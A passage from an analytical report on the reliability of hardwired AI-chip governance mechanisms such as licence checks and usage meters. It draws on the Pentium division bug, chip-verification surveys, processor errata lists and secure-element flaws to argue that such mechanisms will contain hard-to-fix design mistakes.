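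Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, gives a different account in *The Pentium Chronicles*. He writes that the Pentium was going to use the 486's table until managers pressed the engineers to save space shortly before release. The engineers shrank the table and produced a proof that the smaller version would work. The proof was faulty, but the testers trusted it and did not test the change thoroughly.

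Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table, because it divided one binary digit at a time. The Pentium's circuit also had eight unused rows, which anyone trying to save space could have removed. Colwell worked in Oregon and Intel designed the Pentium in California, so Shirriff suspects Colwell heard the story second-hand.

The silicon is the best evidence of what was wrong with the table, though it can't show who made the mistake or whether anyone wrote a proof. Which account is right matters because different checks would have caught different mistakes. Comparing the finished circuit with the engineers' table would have revealed entries dropped by a script, but not errors in the engineers' table itself. The Pentium had a built-in circuit that checked the whole table against a checksum. On Shirriff's account, the values Intel intended were themselves wrong, so this circuit could only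 confirm that the table matched them.

### Pratt's lessons about testing and proof

Pratt drew two lessons for engineers. The first is that tests can miss errors in parts of a design that engineers believe nothing can reach. A thorough test plan tries to exercise every part of a system, but nobody writes a test for a table entry that no division is supposed to use. If a division does use that entry, the tests will have missed any error in it. Pratt thought random tests had a better chance of finding such errors, because they don't depend on what the engineers believe.

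Random tests could have found this bug only on a finished chip, because simulators were far too slow. By Pratt's figures, a Pentium could carry out 9 billion divisions in about 75 minutes of division time. A few days of random divisions, checked against a 486, would probably have exposed the fault. Shirriff notes that Intel would have caught the bug if it had caused errors more often, and that customers would never have noticed it if the errors had been much rarer.

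The second lesson is that checking a proof by hand can be worse than having no proof. People often overlook mistakes in long arguments, but once they have checked one they feel sure of it and see little reason to have a computer check it too. Using computer-checked proofs is sensible, and Intel later adopted them for its arithmetic circuits. But the Pentium is weak evidence for the lesson, because the story of a faulty proof comes from Colwell, whose account has the most problems. To catch the bug, a computer-checked proof would also have had to cover the table and the carry-save adder together, because a proof that the table matched the designers' formula would have passed even though the formula was wrong.

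### A smaller table and a fix that needed new chips

Shirriff compared a flawed chip with a corrected one and found that Intel had fixed the bug by removing hundreds of transistors, not by adding them as newspapers had reported. Intel put a 2 in every unused cell of the table as well as in the missing entries. This removed the jagged border between the 2s and the unused cells, which had taken many rows of circuitry to encode, and cut the circuit from 112 rows to 74.

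The new table also works even if the top line is drawn incorrectly, so the same mathematical mistake would have done no harm had Intel used this table from the start. Designers of a fixed licence check could likewise work out what the circuit would do in each supposedly impossible case and choose the least harmful response.

Intel could correct the table only in new chips. The Pentium's microcode was in read-only memory, and Intel had provided no way to override it. Even a microcode patch could not have rewritten the table, which was a separate circuit. At best, it might have kept divisions from using the bad entries.

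Software could work around the flaw, but only in programs that their makers had updated. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a workaround that checks each divisor for the dangerous pattern and, if it finds one, multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the answer unchanged. A divisor just below 24/16 becomes just below 22.5/16, well away from all five dangerous values. Thomas Nicely estimated that this slowed programs by perhaps 20%. Turning off the chip's floating-point unit protected older programs too, but could make them five or ten times slower.

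Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, released in 1995, could accept microcode patches. It had a small writable memory that held up to 60 microinstructions, which Intel had added to help its engineers debug and test the chip. According to Shirriff, the division bug made Intel see the memory's value for correcting mistakes after sale. The idea was older, since IBM's mainframes of the 1960s stored microcode on replaceable plastic sheets.

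### From internal discovery to a full recall

Intel launched the Pentium in May 1993, after what its president, Andy Grove, called the most extensive testing programme in the company's history. Testing continued after the launch, and Grove (1994) wrote in *My Perspective on Pentium*, a post to an online forum, that Intel found the division error in the summer of 1994. A team of mathematicians and scientists studied the error for months and concluded that a computer would probably break down for some other reason before its owner encountered it. Intel included the correction in the next stepping, along with its other fixes, without telling the public.

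Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several computers to study pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. On June 13, 1994, he noticed that one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He spent months looking for mistakes in his own program and found a bug in the compiler. After he dealt with that, a new discrepancy appeared on October 4. He traced it to a single calculation, 1 ÷ 824633702441.

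Nicely had caught the error by running the same calculation on a Pentium and a 486 and comparing the results. To rule out causes other than the processor, he repeated the calculation in other programming languages and in a spreadsheet, tried it with the floating-point unit turned off, and tested two more Pentiums, one of them on display in an office-supply shop. By October 22 he was certain the processor was at fault, and two days later he contacted Intel's technical support. After six days without a useful answer, he emailed several writers and magazines to ask whether other Pentiums had the same fault.

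The trade newspaper *Electronic Engineering Times* published the story on November 7. Intel said it would replace chips only for people who could show that they needed the accuracy. Grove explained in a post on November 27 that customers would telephone Intel and discuss their work with a technically trained employee, who would help decide whether they needed a new chip. Many owners were furious that Intel would judge this for them.

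On December 12, IBM, which made a competing processor, stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. It said spreadsheet users might encounter an error as often as once every 24 days, while Intel's estimate for a typical user was once every 27,000 years. Nicely thought IBM's analysis seriously exaggerated the danger and Intel's figure was closer to the truth, if slightly optimistic. He pointed out that nobody else had reported the error in more than a year of worldwide use.

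On December 20, Intel gave in and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time in the computer's life. In Intel's announcement (1994), Grove said of the earlier policy, "To some people, this policy seemed arrogant and uncaring." The company still said that most people did not need a new chip.

### What the $475 million paid for

Intel recorded the $475 million charge in the last quarter of 1994. Its annual report says this covered replacement costs, replacement materials, and the lost value of flawed chips still in stock. Without the charge, pre-tax profit for the year would have been about 13% higher. The report also describes lawsuits from shareholders and customers. A court had dismissed the shareholder cases by February 1995, and Intel expected no serious financial damage from the customer cases.

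The annual report does not give the number of chips that owners returned. In January, Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1995) estimated that the charge would cover 1.5 million returned chips and 500,000 scrapped ones. In April, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Computers* (Hill, 1995) put returns at about half a million of the 5.5 million flawed Pentiums sold, with another 1.5 million in Intel's warehouse. Intel would not disclose the number of returns, so Hill relied on data from computer makers and shops. His figures are probably better than the January estimate because several months of returns had come in by then. Intel also told him that the unsold stock accounted for about half of the charge, or roughly $160 per unsold chip.

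Hill argued that Intel could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by offering free replacements immediately. Doing so could plausibly have reduced the cost of exchanges, but Intel would have saved money on unsold stock only if customers had kept buying chips they knew were flawed.

Few owners took up the offer. Hill estimated that companies and other large users returned about a quarter of their chips, while at most 3% of home users asked for a replacement. About 5 million flawed Pentiums stayed with their owners, even though a replacement was free and could only improve their computers. A licence check that failed open would give owners a reason to keep the flawed chip, so a voluntary exchange would probably recover even fewer.

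Nicely did not think the bug was worth spending more than $100 million to correct, and he feared that the recall would encourage chipmakers to keep future flaws secret. But in 1995 Intel began publishing its list of Pentium errata, and the division bug was one of 21 entries. In its *Form 10-K* (1995), an annual filing with the US securities regulator, Intel told investors that despite rigorous testing it could not promise that any design would be flawless.

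## How often chips contain design mistakes

The Pentium's errata list had 21 entries in 1995. Two lists that Intel published in July 2026, for newer processors, have 37 and 29. Such lists show which design mistakes remain in chips on sale. A separate measure, first-silicon success, shows how often the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. The two measures can differ because a company can correct a bad first version before selling the chip, and a chip that went into production at the first attempt can still have a long errata list.

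### How often the first version is good enough

The main source on first-silicon success is a survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells software for designing and checking chips. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects succeeded with the first version of their chip, according to *Part 12*, Siemens' write-up of the 2022 survey. The share was 24% in 2022. Siemens reported in September that it fell to 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

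Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, the latest survey, had 604 participants: 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, which are chips with fixed circuits, and 284 on FPGAs, the reprogrammable chips that engineers also use to test designs. The 5% applies to the fixed chips. If all 320 people answered the question, about 16 reported success, and sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 14%.

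A change in who answers the survey could explain some of the fall from 24% to 14%. Until 2022, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including the members of its own training site. Since 2024, an outside firm has recruited them and checked that they have relevant experience. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The new method seems to reach more people who are responsible for whole systems, and they may hear about failures that a specialist in one part of the chip does not.

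Siemens recruited participants the same way in 2024 and 2026, so the fall from 14% to 5% doesn't have that problem. A smaller problem is that more of the 2026 participants worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, as Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out. These chips are difficult to design, so a larger share of them would lower the average even if nobody's work had got worse. The 5% is therefore a less reliable measure of the trend, though it is more representative of AI chips.

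Mistakes in logic and function remain a major cause of respins. Participants in the 2026 survey also named firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the survey, warns in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) against singling out one of these as the explanation. The survey found several simultaneous changes, including increases in embedded software and security requirements, but its data can't establish that any of them lowers first-silicon success.

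In the 2022 survey, the leading root cause of logic mistakes was an error in the design itself, and engineers also often complained about specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, said that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey were caused by design errors due to changes in the specification. Governance mechanisms look especially exposed to this problem because their specifications start from a law or an agreement between countries, and negotiators may still be changing the wording after engineers have begun work.

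The surveys also do not suggest that small designs are safer. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) notes a surprising finding from 2014 that smaller designs were less likely to succeed at the first attempt. This is only weak evidence against Petrie's small security block, because the survey covers whole chips, and many small chips have problems that a licence check would mostly avoid. In 2022, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates needed respins because of their analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. Siemens links these failures to demand for small sensor chips. A licence check is almost entirely digital, except perhaps for the random number generator in Petrie's main design, since such generators usually rely on electrical noise.

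### What a failed first version means

Companies normally correct the problems in a failed first version before they sell the chip, so a first failure does not mean that the product on sale is defective. Semiconductor Engineering says the survey measures whether a design is functionally correct and manufacturable, so a chip can fail because the factory can't make it reliably or because it uses too much power. Some large chipmakers budget for as many as four respins, which gives their engineers less reason to insist on a perfect first attempt.

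The low success rate could help a hardwired mechanism. If nearly every project makes a second version, engineers who find a mistake in the licence check early enough can correct it in a respin that the company was already going to pay for. However, they are much more likely to miss a mistake that makes the check accept old licences than one that makes it reject valid ones.

The survey's closest measure of mistakes in finished products covers only FPGA projects. Among the participants who answered, 98% said at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production. The share may well be lower for fixed chips, because FPGA teams can load a corrected design after sale and so have less reason to keep testing. Errata sheets are better evidence for fixed chips because they describe the mistakes themselves.

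### One list, and one entry in full

Intel's July 2026 list for its Core Series 3 processors contains 37 errata. The list had 33 when Intel first published it in April, and Intel added one in May and three in July. Intel labels 36 of them "No Fix". The other, labelled "Fixed", could hang the computer when several processor cores woke up at the same moment. Intel probably fixed it in firmware rather than by changing the chip, because the list covers only one stepping (revision of the silicon) and mentions a possible workaround in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

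Erratum WCL012, a simple example of an entry, concerns the last-level cache, a fast memory that the processor checks for data before going to the much slower main memory. One counter records how often the processor checks this cache, and another records how often the data is not there. Programmers use these counts to find out why a program is slow. Intel describes both events as "architectural", its term for events that should work the same way across its processors.

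Intel says both counters count everything twice, so software reads double the true number. It says it has identified no workaround, but adds that software can divide the result by two. The status is "No Fix", so every chip of this stepping will double-count for as long as it works.

This mistake does almost no harm to a programmer who wants to know what share of the searches failed, because the two errors cancel out when one count is divided by the other. A licence meter would use the count itself, so the error would remain. If a chip used up its allowance twice as fast as it should, a customer who bought 1,000 hours of computation would get 500.

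### Counters that miscount

Seven of the 37 errata concern performance counters like these, and an eighth concerns a log of their results. Three of the eight make a count too high, four make it too low, and one stops some counters while the processor is in a light sleep that programs can request.

The direction of a counting error matters to a regulator, and so does whether the error is constant. If a meter always counts double, the regulator can double the allowance in every licence without changing the chip. Most of Intel's counter errata are harder to correct for because the error depends on what the chip is doing, so no single correction works for every program. For example, one counter misses part of any wait for memory that lasts longer than 256 clock cycles. Another, which should count a class of multiplications, may leave out one particular multiplication instruction.

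The missing multiplication shows how a mistake in a licence meter could allow unmetered computation. Suppose the meter counted each multiplication against the chip's allowance but missed those done by one instruction. An ordinary customer might rarely use that instruction, but a customer who knew about the mistake could rewrite a program to use it wherever possible, and those multiplications would not reduce the allowance. To the regulator, the chip would look like a validly licensed chip that was often idle, because its allowance would run down slowly.

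These entries show that a company with decades of experience still makes counting mistakes that get past all its checks, including one as plain as counting everything twice. They don't give the chance that any particular meter is wrong. A modern processor can count hundreds of different events, and Intel has less reason to perfect a tool for programmers than a regulator would have to perfect a licence meter. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie's firmware version does, is also simpler than counting stalls or cache misses.

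### Limits that do not hold

The second list covers Intel's Xeon 6900E+ series, server processors with up to 288 cores. Intel (2026) labelled all 29 errata in the list's first edition "No Fix".

| | Core Series 3 | Xeon 6900E+ |
|---|---|---|
| Errata | 37 | 29 |
| Labelled "No Fix" | 36 | 29 |
| Involve a wrong count | 8 | 5 |
| Can hang or crash the whole system | 2 | 5 |
| No workaround or other advice | 26 | 17 |

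The first Xeon erratum affects a feature that limits how fast a program can use memory, so that one customer's program doesn't slow down another's. Intel says it can't guarantee that the strictest setting will slow a program as much as it should. Some proposed licence checks would also slow a chip instead of stopping it, and a similar mistake in one of them would let an unlicensed chip run faster than the rule allows.

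In another Xeon erratum, the processor fails to record that a server's management controller has limited the speed of the cores. It should set a flag and add to a counter, but it does neither. An inspector who relied on the counter would see zero and conclude that nobody had ever imposed the limit.

The Core list has similar failures. One feature should raise an alarm when a program locks the memory in a way that holds up the other cores, but it can miss some cases unless another feature is also on. In certain configurations, the processor should alert the software supervising virtual machines when one of them reads a particular register, but it may return the data without an alert. A filter that should compare two 64-bit numbers ignores the top 12 bits. A licence check that ignored the same bits when comparing device numbers could accept a licence meant for another chip.

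None of these features is a governance mechanism, and Intel has seen no effect on commercial software from the errata in some of them. But their designers were trying to make them enforce a limit or record an event correctly under every combination of conditions, as a governance mechanism must.

### What 14 years of lists have in common

*RemembERR* (2022), a database built at the Swiss university ETH Zürich, covers the public errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Many of its 2,563 entries described the same mistake in different documents. Removing the duplicates left 1,128 separate errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two researchers then classified every erratum independently, spending about 30 hours each, and settled their disagreements over seven rounds of discussion.

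In the study, 49% of the errata appear only when two or more kinds of trigger occur together. Changes to the processor's internal settings and moves into and out of power-saving states were among the most common triggers. A test that varies one condition at a time will therefore miss almost half of the known mistakes. Similarly, testing a licence check with old licences and sleep states separately could miss a mistake that appears only when an old licence is presented just as the chip wakes up. Power changes matter especially in Petrie's hardwired design because each block's allowance is supposed to disappear when the power goes off, and the designers have to decide what happens when only part of the chip goes to sleep.

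The need for several triggers protects ordinary users, who will seldom produce the right combination by accident, but it offers much less protection against an owner who wants the check to fail. Once someone has worked out the combination, the owner can produce it on purpose as often as necessary, much as Pratt could make a flawed Pentium fail far more often by choosing the numbers.

*RemembERR* found that Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata and AMD suggested none for 28.1%. In Intel's 2026 lists, 70% of the Core errata and 59% of the Xeon errata have neither a workaround nor any other advice. The two counts may follow different rules, and two lists are too few to show a trend, but there is no sign in them that workarounds are becoming more common.

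*RemembERR* found errata that survived 11 generations of processors, and three of the 29 errata on the 2026 Xeon list also appear on the Core list. Sarangi and two colleagues, however, reported in 2006 that serious defects very rarely persisted from one generation to the next. The findings may differ because the older study followed only serious defects, in processors whose designs changed a great deal between generations, while *RemembERR* includes minor defects that a maker might knowingly leave unfixed.

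The persistence of design mistakes matters for governance because a company with a working licence check will probably copy it into its next chip. Reuse gives engineers more time to find mistakes, but it also carries any mistake that nobody has found or will pay to correct into several generations of chips.

### Where the mistakes are

*Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* sorts the published errors of two processor families from the early 2000s by the part of the chip involved. AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron had 63 errors, and Intel's Pentium 4 had 109. Only 7 of AMD's errors and 18 of Intel's were in the pipeline core, which carries out ordinary instructions.

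New features, such as power management and support for longer numbers, accounted for up to 13 of AMD's errors and 37 of Intel's. Peripheral features, which include error reporting and debugging aids, accounted for up to 13 more of AMD's and 22 more of Intel's. These are upper limits because a few errors fall into more than one group. Most of the rest involved interrupts, memory, communication between processors, or electrical conditions. The errors in peripheral features included counters that were off by one or went wrong when they ran out of digits, the same kind of mistake as the eight-wire licence number that rejects licence 256.

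In *Phoenix*, Sarangi, Tiwari and Torrellas (2006) found a similar pattern in ten processors from AMD, Intel, IBM and Motorola. Memory systems and other parts outside the core had more of the serious defects. They explain that engineers test the inner core more thoroughly and reuse more of it from earlier projects, so its old mistakes have had time to be found.

A first licence check would be a new feature that most of a chip's customers had no use for. Designers should therefore expect it to have more mistakes than a mature part of the same size. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because neither study measured how much circuitry each group contains. If new and peripheral features took up half of a chip, finding half of the errors in them would not show that they were more error-prone than the rest.

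### Are most errata harmless?

Someone who thinks hardwiring is safe could accept these numbers but argue that they hardly matter, since billions of people use processors with dozens of known errata and never notice. Intel's lists partly support this argument. For nine of the 37 Core errata, Intel knows of no effect on how the chip works, or has never seen the problem outside artificial tests or with commercial products. In one of the nine, a USB port may send 15 signals where the standard requires 16, but the device at the other end needs to detect only two.

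But five of the Xeon errata labeled "No Fix" can hang or crash a whole server, so the label doesn't prove that an erratum is harmless. Intel may have judged that the conditions are too rare to justify new silicon, or that its customers can avoid them. Either may be a sensible reason for a company selling servers to leave a mistake unfixed. But the decision depends on whom the mistake affects and how often, and both could be different for a governance mechanism.

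Researchers disagree about how many errata are important, largely because they define importance differently. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* counts an error as important if it could affect customers, unless the maker says it is no cause for concern, or if it was found in the laboratory and the maker plans to fix it. The paper concludes that about 90% of errata are important. Its figures support this for AMD, but give 83% for the Pentium 4.

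*Phoenix* uses a stricter test and finds slightly more than 25 critical defects per processor, out of an average of 51 defects. Fewer than 60% of the critical defects had a workaround. Both papers propose adding hardware that can patch design errors after sale, so their authors had some incentive to regard the errors as serious.

Some defects that count as harmless under the stricter definition would matter for governance. Sarangi and colleagues class every defect in a performance counter or an error-reporting register as non-critical. That is reasonable for an ordinary processor, because a wrong count misleads a programmer but the program still gives the right answer. If the chip's permission to keep running depends on the count, the same defect becomes critical. The record of security hardware is a better guide than a general errata list to how many errata weaken a chip's security.

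Most errata are in USB ports, memory controllers and other parts that have nothing to do with a licence check, and they would not let anyone evade a rule. But they show how often mistakes get past experienced engineers with large budgets. This happens despite extensive checking, which Siemens found takes up 49% of the time on an average fixed-chip project.

### Mistakes that are missing from the lists

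Errata sheets can also understate how many mistakes a chip contains, because makers can list only the mistakes that someone has found. Intel's list for its Core Ultra processors (Intel, 2023) grew from 11 errata in December 2023 to 56 by October 2024. The July 2026 Xeon list is a first edition, so Intel may add to its 29 entries.

Design mistakes can keep turning up for years. MIT's *Fuzzing*, a set of lecture slides, counts 136 errata over four years in one AMD list, or about three a month. The slides also give a figure of about 8,000 bugs in the original Pentium 4 design. Sarangi and colleagues counted 99 published defects for the Pentium 4 up to late 2004, roughly one for every 80 of those bugs. Intel presumably caught nearly all the others before manufacture, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed, or found and did not publish.

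A longer list of defects doesn't necessarily mean a worse chip. *Phoenix* lists 92 defects for the Pentium III and 33 for the Pentium M, although the Pentium M has about three times as many transistors. The Pentium M has fewer partly because it is simpler in some ways, since it can't work alongside other processors. But the Pentium III's record also covers more than five years and the Pentium M's less than two, so people had much longer to find the Pentium III's defects.

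Disclosure also depends on the maker. Intel knew about the Pentium's division bug for months before Nicely made it public. Intel is much more open now, but errata sheets still give little information about how often each failure occurs. Once a stepping is no longer on sale, Intel may also move its errata to an archive available only on request.

Errata lists are likely to be least complete for mistakes that let an owner break a rule. People usually report an erratum because it has caused them trouble, such as a crashed server or a camera that drops frames. An owner whose chip accepts the same licence twice benefits from the mistake, and so has a good reason not to report it. A regulator could therefore take a short errata list as a sign that a governance mechanism is well designed, even though flaws may have gone unreported. Paying outsiders to look for flaws, as CNAS suggests, would help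 because it gives someone a reason to report them.

### From processors to AI chips

All of these lists describe general-purpose processors, so applying them to AI accelerators requires some judgement. An accelerator repeats the same arithmetic circuits many times, and fewer distinct circuits should mean fewer distinct mistakes. But Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that accelerators run very complex workloads whose behaviour is hard to predict or even describe precisely, which makes the chips difficult to check.

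The survey is more direct evidence, because many of the 2026 participants worked on accelerators and similar chips. Some of the companies designing AI chips are also new to chip design. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found the decline especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. A rule covering every advanced AI chip would require these companies to build the mechanism too, so a regulator could not assume that every licence check came from a team as experienced as Intel's.

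A chip can break the rule even if its licence check is designed correctly. Siemens says the hardest failures appear where parts meet, after engineers have checked each part separately and found it correct. A correct licence check could depend on a faulty counter elsewhere on the chip, or receive its "stop" signal too late when the chip wakes from sleep. For a hardwired mechanism, the count of relevant mistakes therefore includes those in the check itself and in every circuit it relies on.

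## Security hardware that could not be repaired after sale

In *SPECS*, Hicks, Sturton and colleagues (2015) reviewed 301 errata in AMD processors from 2006 to 2013 and judged 28 of them, about one in eleven, to be security-critical. At that rate, Intel's list of 37 errata for the Core Series 3 would contain three or four security-critical ones.

They counted an erratum if it could let an ordinary program read or control parts of the processor reserved for more trusted software, such as the operating system. In 18 of the 28 cases, the processor put a wrong value into a protected register, a small store for settings and results. They classed 13 of those 18 as failures in which the processor effectively ignored a security command from trusted software.

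This definition suits a shared computer, where the attacker is one user among many. The owner of an AI chip has more power because they also control the operating system. An erratum that only the operating system can trigger would not be among the 28, but it could still help an owner defeat a licence check. Conversely, several of the 28 weaken the separation between virtual machines and might have no effect on a licence. The one-in-eleven figure is therefore only a rough guide.

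Hicks and colleagues proposed adding small circuits that monitor the processor as it runs. One enforces the rule that a program can gain higher privileges only through a reset or an exception (an interruption that hands control to the operating system). If privileges rise in any other way, the circuit cancels the change before it takes effect. In a prototype, such circuits detected 12 of 14 bugs modelled on real errata and added less than 5% to the chip's area and power.

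A licence mechanism could have a similar guard that halts the chip if the allowance rises without a valid signature. This would catch some mistakes in the meter, but not the mistake that lets an owner reuse licence 7, because a reused licence still has a valid signature. The guard detects only violations of the rule it enforces, so the rule itself must be right. Hicks and colleagues list a correct specification among their assumptions.

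### A certified chip with a 14-year-old flaw

The devices most similar to a hardwired governance mechanism are small, tamper-resistant ones. An early government-backed example was the Clipper chip. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government access it was supposed to guarantee.

Modern devices of this kind include secure elements, small chips that generate, store and use secret keys without revealing them. Electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets contain these chips. Laboratories evaluate them under the international Common Criteria scheme, and designers of larger systems often treat them as unbreakable.

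*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw in the secure elements of Infineon, one of the largest makers. According to NinjaLab, the French security company where Roche works, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest level. It was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a widely used method of signing data with a private key. The time taken by one step of the arithmetic varied slightly with secret numbers, so a skilled attacker with the chip in hand and expensive equipment could work out the key.

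Every signature the chip produced was still correct. A test that checked only the signatures would have passed the chip every time, because the specification for a signature defines the result but not how long the arithmetic takes. The evaluators were also supposed to look for leaks like this one, but they missed it about 80 times.

The best-known products with the flaw were YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. Roche reported it to their maker, Yubico, on April 19, 2024. On May 21 Yubico released firmware version 5.7, which uses the company's own cryptographic code, and on September 3 it disclosed the flaw in *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024). Nobody can install version 5.7 on an older YubiKey, because Yubico deliberately makes keys whose firmware cannot change. It says that updates, "while potentially convenient, can introduce new vulnerabilities." Petrie argues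 for fixed circuits partly because of the same concern.

Yubico had no active programme to replace the older keys. It rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, and pointed out that owners could protect themselves by keeping hold of their keys and promptly cancelling any they lost. *Yubikey cloning attack*, from heise online, describes the company as playing the flaw down at first, but Yubico's advice was sensible for a login device. NinjaLab also thought that people were safer using an affected YubiKey than none.

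That advice depends on the owner wanting the device to be secure. The owner of an AI chip has constant physical access to it, can afford the equipment, and may be the attacker. If the chip proves its location or reports its usage by signing messages with a secret key, an owner who extracted the key could produce equally valid messages on an ordinary computer. Yubico acknowledges a similar danger for YubiKeys, which contain a key that proves they are genuine. Someone who recovered that key could make a fake that passed as real.

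A flaw like EUCLEAK would do much less harm to Petrie's licence check, because the block contains only the regulator's public key and has no private key to leak. Governance mechanisms that only verify signatures are safer in this respect than mechanisms that have to produce them.

The Infineon flaw also affected other products. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) covers the same flaw in that company's login keys. NinjaLab concluded that every Infineon security chip running Infineon's cryptographic code was vulnerable, including those that protect keys in personal computers, though it had not tried the attack on passports or most of the other products. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* describes an earlier flaw in Infineon's key-generation code that affected chips in millions of computers.

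A regulator that required every chipmaker to use one approved licence block would create the same kind of dependence. The approved block would get more scrutiny than a dozen private ones, but any mistake that reviewers missed would be in every company's chips. Approval can also delay a fix. When NinjaLab published its findings, Infineon already had a patch for its code, but as far as NinjaLab knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

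### Boot code that needed new silicon

Yubico chose to make its firmware permanent, but almost any secure chip needs some permanent code, because its first instructions must be stored where an attacker can't rewrite them. Engineers put these instructions in a read-only memory called the boot ROM. This code checks the maker's signature on the next piece of software before running it. Everything that loads afterwards depends on that check, as FlexHEG's updates would.

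Texas Instruments (2020) lists a flaw in the boot ROM of its DRA821U processors. To save memory, the code took some of the numbers that define the signature method from the certificate it was checking, so a certificate signed with the wrong private key could pass. Designers of a licence block would also be under pressure to make it smaller, because Petrie's design repeats the block thousands of times on each chip, and removing one gate from the block saves thousands per chip.

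The fullest public account of correcting a boot ROM concerns the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, complete computer on one chip) that sells for about a dollar. Raspberry Pi, the British company that designed it, launched it in August 2024 with secure boot and one-time fuses for storing secret data, and offered a prize to anyone who could break its security.

Several people succeeded. Three of the flaws they found were in the boot ROM. A fourth, erratum 16, was in the circuitry around the fuse memory, which could misbehave if its power was interrupted. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says that erratum 16 had no available mitigation and that a future stepping would probably correct it.

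The corrected stepping, called A4, arrived at the end of July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers made all the corrections by changing only the chip's wiring layers, including those that hold the boot ROM's contents. They tested some of the corrections in an intermediate stepping, A3. The company moved all production to A4 and withdrew the remaining stock of the original version from distributors.

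This is close to the best result a maker can expect with a hardwired mistake. Raspberry Pi had looked for problems early, all the security fixes it made fitted into the cheaper kind of respin, and the new chip could directly replace the old one. The fix still took almost a year from launch. By then the company had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the old chip, and other manufacturers had put it into their products. The announcement offers no exchange for those chips, so their flaws will remain.

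One flaw also remains in A4. A competitor read part of the fuse memory through slow and expensive laboratory work on the chip itself, and Raspberry Pi responded with advice on how to store secrets so that a partial reading reveals less. This flaw would not matter for a governance block that stores only a public key, but it could matter a great deal for Petrie's backup blocks, each of which would hold 10,000 secret digits.

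### Open designs and clean records

Companies rarely publish the mistakes they catch before a chip goes on sale, but two open projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, show more of this work. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra so that different companies could build the same security block into their chips. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip.

The last of the three numbers in a Caliptra version rises with each round of bug fixes. *Caliptra releases*, a list kept by CHIPS Alliance, which runs the project, warns companies to use only version 2.0.2 or later of the 2.0 circuit design, because earlier ones are not compatible with the boot ROM. A company still designing its chip can switch to 2.0.2 by downloading new files, but one that sent 2.0.0 for manufacture would need a respin, because the circuit and the ROM have to match and both are permanent.

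CHIPS Alliance's *Known limitations* covers a communications block that designers can use with Caliptra. In one release, the block accepts a command to set its address even if it already has one. In another release, it rejects a request for data when it has none ready but does not record the request. Both faults are minor and resemble faults in Intel's lists. A third listed problem does not affect Caliptra because Caliptra doesn't use that part of the circuit.

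OpenTitan's team sent its chip for manufacture as an engineering sample before preparing the production version. *Earlgrey PROD M2*, a release note from between the two, describes changes to the design. The team made parts of it smaller, removed one layer of the scrambling that protects data in memory, and added a way to turn on debugging later. Blocks without major changes since the sample had already reached an advanced stage of checking, but the rest were guaranteed only to have reached an early stage. The team settled the feature list first and left most of the security hardening and checking until afterwards. Changing a governance rule after that point would send finished blocks back to an early stage of checking.

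A collection of published flaws cannot show how often security blocks fail, because it leaves out the blocks that work. Some parts of the devices above have clean records so far. Caliptra's firmware has a security number that its developers raise when they fix a security-critical problem and want chips to refuse older releases. The number is still zero for every listed combination of versions. This is mildly encouraging, but the number covers only the updatable firmware, not the fixed circuits and ROM.

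Raspberry Pi has stronger evidence that the code that decrypts software when the RP2350 starts is secure. In July 2025, it offered $20,000 for a practical way to extract the key by measuring the chip as it worked, the general kind of leak that Roche found in Infineon's chips. After almost six months, nobody had won, so the company made the challenge easier by removing one of the code's main protections, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. Because the prize gave people a reason to report a flaw, the lack of reports is better evidence than it would be from ordinary customers. But $20,000 is small compared with the value of unlocking thousands of AI chips, and Raspberry Pi could have replaced the code if someone had broken it, because it is software.

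In 2023, Infineon's ECDSA code would have been the best available example of a clean record. It had been in use for more than a decade and had passed dozens of top-level evaluations, but it already contained the flaw that was found later. A clean record is good evidence that a block has no flaws of the kinds people have looked for, but weaker evidence that it has no others.

### A flaw that customers could avoid only by losing half the instructions

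Makers can sometimes avoid a hardware flaw by turning off the part that contains it. GhostWrite, a flaw in the XuanTie C910 processor, shows how much a chip can lose this way. T-Head, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, designed the C910, which uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Michely (2024) reports in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* that the flaw lets an ordinary program read and change any part of the computer's memory, bypassing the protections that keep programs apart.

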